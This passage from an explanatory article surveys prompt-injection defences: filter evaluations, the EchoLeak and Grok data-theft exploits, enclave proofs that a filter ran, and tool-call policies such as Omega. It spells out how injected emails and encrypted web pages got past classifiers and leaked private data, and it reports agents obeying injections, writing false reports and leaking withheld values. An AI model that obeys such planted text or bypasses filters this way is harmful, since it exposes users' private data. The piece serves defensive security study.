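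| Nasr and colleagues, DataSentinel | Published method, scores based on both models | Reinforcement learning, in repeated sessions of five attempts | Text passed the check and the main model did the attacker's task | Over 80% accuracy on that task |
| Zou and colleagues, PIShield | Everything, including model weights | Gradient search, 100 steps per text | Filter missed the text | 0–2% |
| Qin and colleagues, BASIS | Probe scores and model internals | Gradient search or a genetic algorithm, 50 texts per condition | Text got through and the model obeyed it | 24% at worst, otherwise 0% |
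| Munirathinam, full program | Source code and settings | One rewrite per text, aimed at one detector | No detector blocked the text | 0 of 20 |

PIShield did well even though Zou and colleagues tested it under conditions that favoured the attacker. They gave their attacker more information than Nasr and colleagues gave their search program, and they counted every text the filter missed as a successful attack, even if it would have failed to control the main model.

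The search method is the more likely explanation. Gradient search often produces strange strings of tokens, and Zou and colleagues ran it for 100 steps, while the original version uses 500. They didn't try an attacker that rewrites the injection in fluent language hundreds of times, which is what broke the four older filters. Still, gradient search did weaken BASIS and the other probe, so PIShield's resistance to it is some evidence of robustness. That evidence would be stronger if someone ran the same attack, with the same budget, on a filter already known to be breakable. A proposed standard for reporting these tests is meant to make such comparisons easier.

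As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published an adaptive attack on PIShield, BASIS or the whole of prompt-shield. Liu and colleagues retested PIShield, but with a fixed attack, and three of the four had helped to develop PIShield. Yin and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on PIShield, left it out of their adaptive tests. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-evaluates several text filters for agents, again with static attacks, and describes their detection rates as upper bounds. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker could make a model's internal state look harmless, but doesn't test this.

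## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Grok: injections that reached private data in deployed products

The adaptive attacks on published defences used test environments with invented data, but security researchers have also tried prompt injection on products in everyday use. EchoLeak, a flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2025, let a stranger's email extract internal documents through Microsoft 365 Copilot. In August 2026 another team reported that a web page could extract a user's prompts from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Both attacks got past an input filter and sent the data out through an output that the product allowed, so an enclave would not have stopped either.

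### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers. When an employee asks it a question, it searches their mailbox, files and Teams chats and gives the relevant material to a language model. Outsiders can send email to the mailboxes it searches, even though they can't use the company's Copilot themselves.

Researchers at Aim Security, a firm that sold protection for AI systems, found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private information. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account. The victim didn't have to open the email or click anything, and only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email along with other material. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put private information into the address of an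 image. When the victim's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker's server.

The attacker could get anything in Copilot's context at the time, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had retrieved. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the retrieved material could be OneDrive documents, SharePoint pages or Teams conversations.

Ravia names four protections that failed:

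1. The input filter was a set of classifiers that Microsoft calls XPIA, for "cross-prompt injection attack". It was supposed to stop injections before they reached the model. The researchers' email read like instructions to the employee, not to an AI, and the filter let it through.
2. Copilot removes links and images that point to outside addresses from its answers. It didn't recognise every way of writing them.
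3. The browser would load images only from a list of approved addresses. A Microsoft service on that list could pass a request on to an outside server.
4. Copilot normally cites the material it has used. The email persuaded the model not to cite it.

Ravia also describes the main attack as a chain of three vulnerabilities. The two counts are compatible because the data could leave once the first three protections had failed. The fourth failure only made the theft harder to notice, as when Ruth's summary left out the forwarded valuation. The count comes from the discoverers. Microsoft's public record of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces, describes it only as "AI command injection" and doesn't name the protections. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, also describes a chain of bypasses that includes the classifier and the link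 removal.

The filter's failure was therefore necessary for the theft but not sufficient. The second and third failures were fairly ordinary software errors, which a programmer can correct once they are known. The filter's error is harder to correct, because a colleague might send an honest email worded much like the malicious one. Ravia thinks detecting such a malicious email is inherently difficult, though not impossible.

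WhatsApp's summariser had a similar problem with links, which Meta fixed by displaying every summary as plain text. Microsoft wanted to keep useful links to a company's own documents, so its software had to block only the bad links, and the attackers found some that it missed.

### Microsoft's repair

Aim Security warned Microsoft of the flaw in January 2025, and it became public on 11 June. The Decoder reports that Microsoft released a first fix in April but that new problems appeared in May. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* instead reports that the April fix was ready but the new problems delayed it. It adds that Microsoft first tried to block the attack's routes through the affected apps, which failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and there were so many routes to cover.

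Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. For more protection, customers can stop Copilot from processing external email, but SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* warns that such controls may make Copilot less useful.

There are no known victims. Microsoft told Aim Security that no customers were affected, and GCVE's copy of the record includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no exploitation as of 14 June 2025. Because Microsoft runs the service, it was in the best position to check, but outsiders can't easily repeat that check.

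Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. Copilot met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, and he described the exploit's underlying technique as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. According to Ravia, those earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile document or could leak only tightly limited data.

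This type of problem continued after the repair. In June 2026 Microsoft published another advisory, also titled *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), for a command injection flaw that let an outsider obtain information over a network. That description would also fit a conventional software bug. But two months later, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentioned an attack in which a hidden input made Copilot leak a password.

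### Grok and the unreadable web page

SC Media reported that Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI, built a web page that made Grok send a user's private data to an outside server. The user only had to ask Grok to summarise the page, with no further click or confirmation. An attacker would first have to get the victim interested in the page, whereas the hostile email in EchoLeak arrived without the victim's help.

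The press reports differ on how much data was exposed. *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* (Paganini, 2026) refers to the user's full chat history. According to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, the attack sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and all of their prompts in that conversation. That is less than a full history, but a single conversation could still include very private details, such as questions about a diagnosis or a divorce.

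The page's instructions were encrypted, so the input filter received only meaningless characters and passed them on. Grok later decrypted the instructions while working on the page and followed them. By then, it treated the text as its own output instead of something a stranger had written. The reports describe the filter only as a guardrail that scans text, so it isn't clear which product or model xAI was using.

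Adversa tried the attack about 20 times between June and August and succeeded in roughly 40% of attempts, according to Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data Using Encrypted Prompt Injection*. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Nothing blocked the attack in the other attempts, which failed because Grok made mistakes in recovering the text.

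Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* says xAI did not respond, but The Register, Cyber Security News and Paganini say it initially acknowledged the report. xAI didn't reply to two follow-ups in August, and Adversa could still carry out the attack on 19 August. SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, didn't answer The Register's questions.

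Nobody had reported real victims or a public fix by then. The Grok case is also less well established than EchoLeak, because Microsoft confirmed its flaw, while the reports on Grok rely mainly on Adversa, a company that sells security services.

Utevsky used the same technique to get disguised text past the filters on Google's Gemini as well, and it produced material that its safety rules normally block, though this worked much less often by August. He couldn't use the technique to steal data in the same way. The Register quotes his explanation that Gemini doesn't let the code it runs reach outside websites.

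### What an enclave would have changed

SecurityWeek wrote in its summary that the Grok page was decrypted "inside a trusted execution environment", which is another name for an enclave. Here the phrase refers to Grok's code sandbox, a confined space where the model runs programs. An enclave protects the code inside it from the rest of the system, and a sandbox does the opposite.

The table shows how both attacks would have proceeded if each company had run its assistant, including the input filter, in a real enclave.

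| Event | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Grok | What the enclave would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text arrives | In an email | On a web page that the user asks about | Nothing, because approved software fetches the text as part of its job |
| The filter inspects it | Misjudges readable text | Sees text it can't interpret | The customer could verify that the filter was part of the approved software, but its verdict would be the same |
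| The model has both the hostile text and private data | Copilot retrieves messages and files | The session already holds the user's details and prompts | The operator couldn't read the data in memory, but the model still could |
| The model obeys | Writes an answer that contains an image address | Opens a web address | Nothing, because this is genuine output from the approved model |
| The data leaves | In a request from the employee's browser | In a request from Grok's browsing tool | Nothing, because the product allows both requests |

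The cases differ in a way the last row doesn't show. Grok's request to the attacker would have had to cross the enclave's boundary, so software there could have checked the address before the connection opened. Copilot's answer would also have crossed the boundary, but as an encrypted reply to the employee who had asked for it. The dangerous request came afterwards, from a browser on the employee's own computer. Preventing that request would take either a check on the answer before encryption or a stricter browser.

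An enclave could have protected users against the companies' own staff, which neither attack tested. It might also have made it harder to respond to the attacks. Microsoft fixed Copilot without any action by customers, but with an enclave, customers' software would first have needed new approved measurements. Microsoft could also say that nobody had been affected, presumably because it had records to search. An operator that couldn't read prompts or answers would have had fewer records to search.

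### Two ways to miss an injection

The filters failed for different reasons, which affects which remedies could work. Copilot's filter had the whole hostile message in readable form. A better classifier might have caught it, perhaps by flagging a stranger's email that directs anyone to internal information. Ravia calls this pattern an "LLM scope violation" and regards it as the clearest warning sign in the message.

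Even so, the filter checked the email before Copilot combined it with private data. An instruction to find the most sensitive item in a set of documents does little harm when the email is the only document. The same instruction lets an attacker steal data once Copilot adds the employee's files and the browser can load an image.

A filter that was better at judging wording would not have stopped the Grok attack, because the filter could not read the injected text. Blocking all unreadable text would also block harmless pages, which often contain long unreadable strings such as encoded images. The filter could try to decode the text, but it would then need many of the model's abilities. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production* (2025) argues more generally that attackers can get past any filter that works under tighter computing limits than the model it protects.

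Utevsky told The Register that once agents could run code and use tools, the string of text that a guardrail inspects "stopped being the unit of action". An input filter can check only what is present when the input arrives, so it misses instructions that become readable later. It also can't account for which private data the model will have when it acts on them.

Perplexity's browser filters go somewhat further than checking text when it first enters the system, because they also inspect the results of every tool that developers mark as a source of outside text. But a developer could easily leave a code sandbox unmarked, since it only runs the code the model gives it. The Grok case shows the risk of doing so, and a tool's output should count as outside text whenever outside text went into the tool.

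### The cost of checking again

The computing cost of rechecking at every step can be low. At BrowseSafe-Guard's published cost and speed, 100 extra checks in one long task would cost about two cents and take about eight seconds. With the leading general-purpose models that Chen and colleagues tested as detectors, the same checks would cost about $2 to $18.

False positives are the bigger problem. BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly flagged about 7% of clean pages in its adaptive test. If every check had an independent 7% chance of a false alarm, about half of all harmless ten-step tasks would include at least one. A stricter threshold that lowered the rate to 1% would cut that to about 10%, but 63% of hundred-step tasks would still have a false alarm. The true figures are probably lower, because a filter that accepts a page will usually accept an extract from it, but a classifier trained on web pages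 may do worse on program output.

The stricter threshold would also miss more attacks, and repeating a check on the same words adds almost nothing. Running the same classifier on the EchoLeak email again would have given the same result, whereas a check on Grok's recovered text would at least have had readable input.

These later checks would have to run inside the enclave too, and each one adds code that someone has to review. The developer also needs a way to investigate alarms. Adversa recommends logging every tool call with its full contents, but those logs would contain the data that the enclave keeps from the operator, so the customer would have to store them.

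A developer could reduce the number of checks by repeating them only after a tool has decoded, translated or otherwise transformed outside text, and before an action that could send private data out. The check before sending would have been useful in both cases, because the image address in Copilot's answer and the web address that Grok opened each contained the stolen data, however innocent or unreadable the original text had been.

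## Proof-of-Guardrail: using an enclave to prove that a filter ran

These later checks protect a user only if they run, and a person using an agent on somebody else's server usually can't tell whether they do. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposed a system in which, for each answer, an enclave signs evidence that a particular public filter ran. In the paper's tests, a user who checked the evidence could detect every attempt at tampering. But one of the two filters missed nearly half of the unsafe items, and the evidence would have been just as valid for those.

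### A developer who skips the filter

The team's project page, Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, uses an invented investment adviser called ALICE Finance Copilot to illustrate the problem. Its developer advertises fact-checked answers but has switched off the fact-checker and written a hidden prompt telling the agent to promote ALICE's own shares. Users can judge the agent only by the advertisement and its answers. The developer won't publish the prompt because it is a trade secret, and Jin and colleagues argue that there is no auditor whom users on every platform would trust.

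The adversary in this threat model is the agent's developer, who may be dishonest or just careless, rather than the author of a hostile email or web page. The enclave is meant to hold the developer to a public promise while keeping the developer's prompt secret. The system offers less privacy than the other enclave products because it doesn't hide the conversation from the developer, who usually relays the messages anyway. Jin and colleagues also trust Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose Nitro Enclaves they use, to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys.

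### The protocol

1. The developer puts the public filter, *g*, into an open-source wrapper program, *f*. All the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls have to pass through *f*.
2. The enclave loads *f*, and the hardware computes its measurement, *m*.
3. The developer loads the private agent, *A*, as a secret input. Because *A* arrives after the measurement, *m* reveals nothing about it.
4. The user sends a message, *x*. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the filter and produces a response, *r* = *g*(*x*, *A*).
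5. The wrapper computes a commitment, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), which ties the response to the message. The enclave signs a document that contains *m* and *d*.
6. The user receives the response with the signed document and can check it offline.

The user makes three checks:

| Check | What the user compares | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The document's signature and certificates with AWS's published root certificate | A genuine enclave produced the document, and nobody has altered it since |
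| Measurement | *m* with the value expected for the public source code | The enclave loaded exactly this version of the wrapper and filter |
| Hash | *d* with a hash of the user's own message and the response they received | The document belongs to this exchange and not to another one |

A developer could cheat and still pass any one of these checks. They could run a wrapper with the filter removed in a genuine enclave, which would give a valid signature but the wrong measurement. Without the hash, they could attach a genuine document to an answer that had never gone through the filter.

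The second check depends on where the expected value comes from. If users copy it from the developer's website and nobody has built the program from its source, a match shows only that the developer ran the program whose value they published. Forough and colleagues list, among the assumptions of their threat model, that the measured code is the code the user means to trust.

The third check is weaker in the team's working demonstration, a Telegram bot, because the hash there covers only the response. A dishonest developer who relays the messages could therefore replace the user's question. If a user asked whether to put all their savings into a new cryptocurrency, the developer could instead ask the agent whether an emergency fund is a good idea, and pass on its "yes" with a valid document.

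### Tampering, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues built the system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and talk to people online for its owner. They tried two filters. Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta, classifies messages and responses as safe or unsafe. Loki extracts the factual claims from a response and checks them by searching the web.

The researchers first simulated a cheating developer. Changing a line of the filter's code produced the wrong measurement in all 10 trials. Changing a random byte of the signed document made the signature invalid in all 100 trials, and changing the response caused a hash mismatch in all 100. Hashes and signatures exist to detect such changes, so these results were expected and confirm that the programmers connected the parts correctly. None of the trials tried to get harmful text past a working filter.

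The enclave added 25 to 38% to the time that the filters and the agent took. For a typical chat message, the user would wait about 3.4 seconds instead of 2.5. Fact-checking took an average of 16 seconds without an enclave and 20 seconds with one. Signing a document added about 100 milliseconds, and the user's check took about 5 milliseconds.

The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that could run the same agent. That is about 18 times as much, or roughly $140 a month instead of $8. A Nitro enclave needs a larger machine because it has to keep all its software, including a Linux kernel, in memory. A hobbyist might object to the price, but a company that handles customers' money probably wouldn't.

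The overhead would have been higher if the models had also run in the enclave. Jin and colleagues called Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to model suppliers, and used an outside service for GPT-5.1, the agent's model. The enclave's measurement covers the code that sends text to Llama Guard and acts on the verdict, but not Llama Guard itself. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the real OpenRouter, but the user still has to trust OpenRouter and its suppliers to run the right model and handle the text properly.

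An 8-billion-parameter filter like Llama Guard 3 would run slowly in this kind of enclave. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a Llama model of that size in a Nitro enclave, which has no GPU, and got fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a rented GPU outside the enclave. Enclaves that include a GPU would reduce the gap, and a much smaller filter might not need a GPU.

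### A valid proof for a missed case

Llama Guard 3 found 54% of the unsafe items in the team's accuracy test, and 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe. For every 100 unsafe items, it would miss 46 and wrongly flag about 38 safe ones. Each miss could reach the user with a valid proof, because the filter did run, even though its verdict was wrong. Loki caught 81% of the non-factual items but also rejected 39% of the factual ones.

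Jin and colleagues publish these figures alongside the proof's results and warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety. That warning may be hard to convey to users. The product mock-up on the project page puts a tick and the words "Guardrail attested" under the answer, and many users would think somebody had checked the advice and found it sound.

Better public filters are available. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, tested a range of public filters on ToxicChat, the collection of real user messages that Jin and colleagues used for their safety tests. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 54 out of 100, close to the 56 that Jin and colleagues found. Qwen3Guard, with half as many parameters, scored 83 on its looser setting and 69 on its strict one. A developer could use Qwen3Guard instead without changing the protocol.

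Neither of the filters that Jin and colleagues tested checks for prompt injection. Llama Guard 3 would probably not flag the stranger's email to Ruth, since a polite request to forward a valuation contains nothing violent, hateful or obviously illegal. Loki checks claims in the agent's answer, and Ruth's summary left something out but contained no false claims.

An injection filter would fit into the same wrapper, which already intercepts everything sent to the agent's model, including tool results. PromptGuard would be a practical choice because its weights are public and it is small enough to run without a GPU. But attestation would not make it harder to fool, and Nasr and colleagues defeated it in their retest.

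### Ways around a filter that runs

A dishonest developer can no longer remove the filter but can still work around it. The developer has the filter's code and writes the agent's private prompt, so they can privately test different prompts against the filter until harmful answers get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users with a valid proof attached. If the filter is a fact-checker like Loki, the developer might not need a jailbreak. A prompt that told the agent to be enthusiastic about ALICE shares, avoid specific figures and never mention the risks would leave few claims to check.

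The demonstration's wrapper also adds a public instruction to give balanced information and recommend a licensed adviser. The developer's own prompt, which users can't read, goes into the same system prompt, and nothing prevents it from contradicting the public instruction.

The other way to bypass the filter is through the wrapper. OpenClaw can execute commands, and the developer's agent enters the enclave after the measurement. If the agent could run arbitrary commands there, it could get the enclave to sign text that had not gone through the filter. In *ClawGuard*, Jin describes the software as a research prototype and states that its assurance assumes nobody can do this. A successful prompt injection might also give an outsider this access, if the agent's tools allowed it. To reduce the risk, Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompts and other non-executable material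 from the developer.

### How the enclave and the filter complement each other

Even so, the enclave and the filter together prevent failures that neither could prevent alone. The enclave keeps the operator from quietly disabling the filter, and the filter checks the text, which the enclave doesn't do. Ruth would benefit most if her supplier were tempted to turn off the filter one month to save money. Without a proof, she probably wouldn't notice, because her morning summaries would look the same.

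When an assistant takes actions, however, the proof arrives too late to prevent them, because the enclave signs it when the response is ready, after the assistant has made its tool calls. Ruth might find an invalid proof on her summary after the valuation had been sent. She would be safer if her software checked the measurement before handing over the mailbox token, as Cohere's proxy does before sending a prompt.

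The commitment covers Ruth's request and the summary, but not the emails the assistant read, the filter's result for each email, or the messages the assistant sent. An investigator could establish that the filter was in place that morning, but not whether it had flagged the stranger's email.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format for such records, which would let one program check receipts from many suppliers. Each receipt ties the model's identity to hashes of its input and output. The format is still a draft. A receipt covers a single run of the model, so Ruth would need a series to reconstruct one morning's work.

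Few people will compare hashes by hand, but software can do it every time. Jin suggests that companies whose services receive requests from other people's agents could also use the proofs. A bank could refuse a payment request from any agent that didn't prove it was running an approved filter. The bank would have experts to choose the filter, but Jin and colleagues expect most casual users to rely on researchers and reviewers.

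### Public and secret filters

The proof makes the filter easier to attack. The measurement is meaningful to a user only if somebody can read the filter's code, so Jin and colleagues require the code to be open source. Attackers can then practice against the filter in private, as they can with Perplexity's published filter. Meta kept WhatsApp's output-checking model private, although Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that full verifiability would require open-source code for every part.

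Sahara AI's *Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe* argues that openness is an advantage overall. The proof rules out the easiest ways to cheat, such as skipping the filter or substituting a weaker one. Cheating then requires fooling a filter that is running, which is harder, and outside researchers can look for weaknesses in a public filter and help fix them. This argument is familiar from cryptography, where a good cipher stays secure after everyone has studied it, but it is less convincing for classifiers. Researchers who study a filter find wordings that it misses, and retraining it on those has so far left others to find.

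A fix to the filter also takes effect only when users stop accepting the old version. A document signed for last year's filter is still genuine, so a developer who preferred the weaker filter could keep running it. Bakos Lang and colleagues found a similar flaw in WhatsApp's summariser that would have let an attacker use old enclave software with known vulnerabilities indefinitely. Meta fixed it by adding a timestamp that the phone checks.

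Keeping a filter secret gives it only limited protection, however. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) describes attacks that find the words with the most influence on a filter's output and alter those first. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield is closed and gives no confidence scores to guide this search. Using scores from Protect AI's open filter instead got more of the altered texts past Microsoft's filter, although the results varied considerably between techniques.

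An attacker can also build an imitation of the filter. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes training substitute models on the behaviour of the filters around ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The ChatGPT substitute was trained only on jailbreaks, but it scored 0.96 on prompt injections, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. With a good imitation, an attacker can test attacks in private almost as if the filter were public.

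Publishing a filter therefore helps attackers least when the product is open to everyone, since they could have subscribed and experimented anyway. It helps them more when only a company's own staff can use the agent, because without the published filter an outsider would have to test each attempt on the real system, where a run of blocked messages might attract attention.

Attestable audits might offer a compromise. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, an auditor sends encrypted tests and a model's owner sends the encrypted model into an enclave, which runs the tests and signs the score. Users can later verify that they are talking to the model that got that score, without anyone publishing the model or the test data. The same method could in principle certify a secret injection filter. Users would learn how well the filter did on a named test, which is arguably more useful than knowing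 that it ran, but they would have to trust the auditor's choice of test.

An auditor could run an adaptive attacker inside the enclave, since a fixed list of attacks would be a poor test. Writing 800 injections of 100 tokens each for a single scenario would take about 12 hours at the speed of Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, and under seven minutes on the GPU they used for comparison.

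## Omega and an output-filter experiment: checking what an agent sends and does

Since any input filter can miss an injection, NCC Group's reviewers advised developers to limit the harm that a hijacked model can do. Meta gave WhatsApp's summariser almost no powers, but an email assistant has to read and send email. Omega, a research system from December 2025, lets agents keep their tools and checks every tool call against a written policy. In its developers' tests, the policies stopped five kinds of injection that succeeded at least 90% of the time without them. In a separate experiment from April 2026, a simple check on a chatbot's replies let no secrets through in thousands of attacks, but the researchers' scoring would have missed a disguised secret.

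*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the principle behind such designs: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a harmful action. The developer then only needs to control the actions that could follow from hostile text, without having to recognise it.

### How Omega confines an agent

Omega comes from *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025). It runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine. By default, all the software inside such a machine has the same privileges, so an agent that an attacker had taken over could interfere with the program meant to restrain it. Omega's design uses a feature of AMD's processors to divide the machine into levels:

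- At the most privileged level, a small monitor sets up the other levels and records measurements of the software as it loads.
- At the middle level, a platform controls storage, the network and the link to the GPU, and a program called the orchestrator starts agents and checks their requests.
- At the lowest level are the agents and the language model. Each agent has its own memory, and none can use the network or the disk directly.

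The hardware prevents software at the lowest level from reading or changing the memory of the levels above. An agent has to send a request to the orchestrator to query the model, call a tool or contact another agent. It has no direct network access, so it can't bypass the checks by opening its own connection.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design for phones and other edge devices. It puts the agent, the model and outside apps in separate confidential virtual machines but doesn't check tool calls against a policy.

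### Policies and records

A tool call names a server, a function on that server and the function's arguments, such as a recipient and a message. An Omega policy sets conditions on these. It can allow only listed servers, files or recipients, compare an amount with a limit, cap the number of times an agent calls a function, or require the user's approval. The orchestrator evaluates the conditions with ordinary code. If a call fails a condition, the orchestrator blocks it and returns an error message, and the agent can try something else.

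Model queries also go through the orchestrator, but Omega's detailed rules mostly cover tool calls and messages between agents. Bodea and colleagues reason that a bad plan from a model query has no outside effect until the agent acts on it. This leaves a gap, because the agent's final answer can also leak data. A policy on tool calls wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, in which the data left through an image address in Copilot's answer.

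For each application, Omega keeps a log of when agents start and stop, their tasks, their model queries and tool calls, the policy decisions and the results. It encrypts the entries and numbers them with a trusted counter, so an operator who altered the log or restored an old copy would leave evidence. The user receives the relevant part of the log with each result. Ruth could see there that her assistant had tried to write to a stranger and that the policy had blocked the message. The proof in Jin and colleagues' system would cover only her request and the summary.

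### Five attacks and their cost

Bodea and colleagues adapted a public benchmark to test five kinds of attack, with 20 user requests for each. The agent ran on GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| Attack | Example | Rule | Success without the policy | Success with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Emails the user's secret keys to an outsider | Only listed recipients | 99.5% | 0% |
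| Repeated action | Buys two guitars instead of one | One purchase per request | 90% | 0% |
| Forbidden file | Opens a file that the agent's instructions put off limits | Only listed files | 100% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Displays the user's login details | Only listed tools | 99.5% | 0% |
| Altered action | Adds 1,000 to a $125 transfer | User must confirm | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

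The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers wrote both the attacks and the matching policies, and used mock tools. A rule that allows one purchase will block the second, so the test mainly confirms that the checking code works. It doesn't show whether a developer who hadn't seen the attack would have written the right rule. The last zero also depends on a user noticing that the amount is wrong.

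The agent didn't always complete the user's task after the policy blocked an attack. The model made the correct tool call for 99% of requests without an injection, 71% with one, and 81% with an injection and the policy on. The error messages evidently helped the agent return to its task in some cases. Bodea and colleagues don't report how often the policy interfered with requests when there was no attack.

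The overhead was modest. Checking a call took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time for a typical request. The whole system was 7% slower per step than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, a lighter form of isolation, partly because of the GPU's confidential mode. It was 5 to 20% faster than giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine.

However, Bodea and colleagues tested a prototype that didn't yet include the hardware levels, which they estimated would slow an agent by no more than 0.03%. Nobody has therefore tested whether an agent able to run hostile code could tamper with Omega's checks.

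### A rule for Ruth's assistant

Suppose Ruth's assistant has a rule that once it has read anything from outside the firm, it may draft emails to anyone but send them only to addresses Ruth had written to before the session began.

Software outside the model has to record that the assistant has read something from outside. The policy defence in *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents, does this by marking whether a session is "tainted". Omega's language has no such term, but a developer could approximate it with the counter for function calls, by allowing a new address only while the assistant has opened no messages.

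If the stranger's email completely fools the model, the assistant finds the valuation, attaches it to a message and calls the sending tool with the stranger's address. The software refuses to send the message because the session is tainted and the address is new. However the stranger words his email, the worst result is a draft that Ruth herself might carelessly send.

The rule has to be precise, though. If the assistant could edit the list of known addresses, an injection could make it add the stranger's address and then write to him. A recipient field can also hold several addresses, and a poorly written program might check only the first. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, collected 33 working variations of this kind, including web addresses that resemble permitted ones. A list of allowed tools would have let 27 through, simple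 checks on the arguments would have let 18 through, and more careful checks would have let 6 through. The strictest policy, which allowed only what the user's task required and kept confidential data out of outgoing messages, would have let one through.

### What the rule permits

Ruth has been exchanging emails with a prospective buyer for months, so the buyer's address is on the list. The stranger could instead hide a paragraph that tells the assistant to write to the buyer that Ruth accepts the last offer. The rule would allow this message, although it is false and could seriously harm her in the negotiation.

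If the stranger were working for the buyer, he could also have the valuation sent to the buyer's usual address. Ruth could prevent that with another rule, such as never letting the assistant attach anything from her accountant. The false acceptance is harder to prevent, because a program can easily check who will receive a message, but not whether the message is true or whether Ruth would want to send it.

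Aljumaily and colleagues found the same weakness when they ran two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, on 13 tasks. Under the strictest policy, the models tried to carry out the attacker's instruction in 64% and 84% of attacks, but only 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks succeeded. All the successful attacks came from one task, in which the agent had to write a report on pressure readings. The injection made it write a false report. The agent had permission to write the report, and the policy didn't check the contents.

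In the same test, a detector combined with markers around outside text did better than the policy, stopping every attack on the larger model. But the attacks were static, unlike those in Nasr and colleagues' retest. The policy's one gap was also predictable from its rules, while a detector's gaps are hard to know in advance.

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, tested rules much like Ruth's on the AgentDojo benchmark. Recipients and other destinations had to appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory, and risky actions such as deletion needed a matching word in the request. The rules blocked 523 of the 588 attacks (89%) that required the agent to change or send something. They blocked over 99% in the banking and office suites, but only 75% in the Slack suite and 66% in the travel suite. The attacks they missed included a phishing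 link sent to a real colleague and an unwanted calendar event, neither of which needed a suspicious destination.

Ali and colleagues replayed the benchmark's prepared tool calls instead of running a live model. Their figure therefore doesn't depend on how susceptible a particular model is to injection, but it also can't show whether an agent would find another way to reach the attacker's goal after a refusal.

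### Who writes the policy

With Omega, the company that provides the agent writes a policy with blanks, and the user fills in values such as permitted recipients. This makes sense because the company knows what each tool can do and Ruth knows her contacts. But she may not foresee that the buyer should receive her emails but not her accounts.

A provider can reduce the burden with cautious defaults. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that refuses any tool its policy doesn't mention. Its standard settings deny email and file tools to everyone except the owner and start with an empty list of permitted web addresses. A company could also split the job between departments. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and Pekker, 2026) describes a design in which the owner of the data sets the most that any agent may see, and the policy for a particular agent can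 only reduce it. In four of the paper's trials, however, the agent used other information to work out an exact value that the policy had withheld, and included it in its final answer.

A fixed policy is a poor match for an assistant that does many different jobs. If Ruth asks the assistant to send a drawing to the address in her colleague Priya's latest email, the address may be new, but sending to it is exactly what she wants. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, have a language model write the rules afresh for each task:

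1. Before the agent starts, the model reads Ruth's request but no outside text, so the stranger can't influence it. It decides where each sensitive value may come from. Here the recipient's address must come from Ruth's request or from a message by Priya.
2. As the agent works, ordinary code labels each piece of text with its source. It relies on the mail system's authentication of the sender, not on a name written in the message.
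3. Before the assistant sends anything, ordinary code checks that the address appears in a permitted source.

The stranger could sign his email "Priya", but the mail system would still identify him as someone else. But an attacker who had taken over Priya's account would pass the check. The method also doesn't cover attacks that mislead the user through the agent's reply. The model could misread an ambiguous request and write a rule that is too loose or too strict.

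### Useful work that a policy blocks

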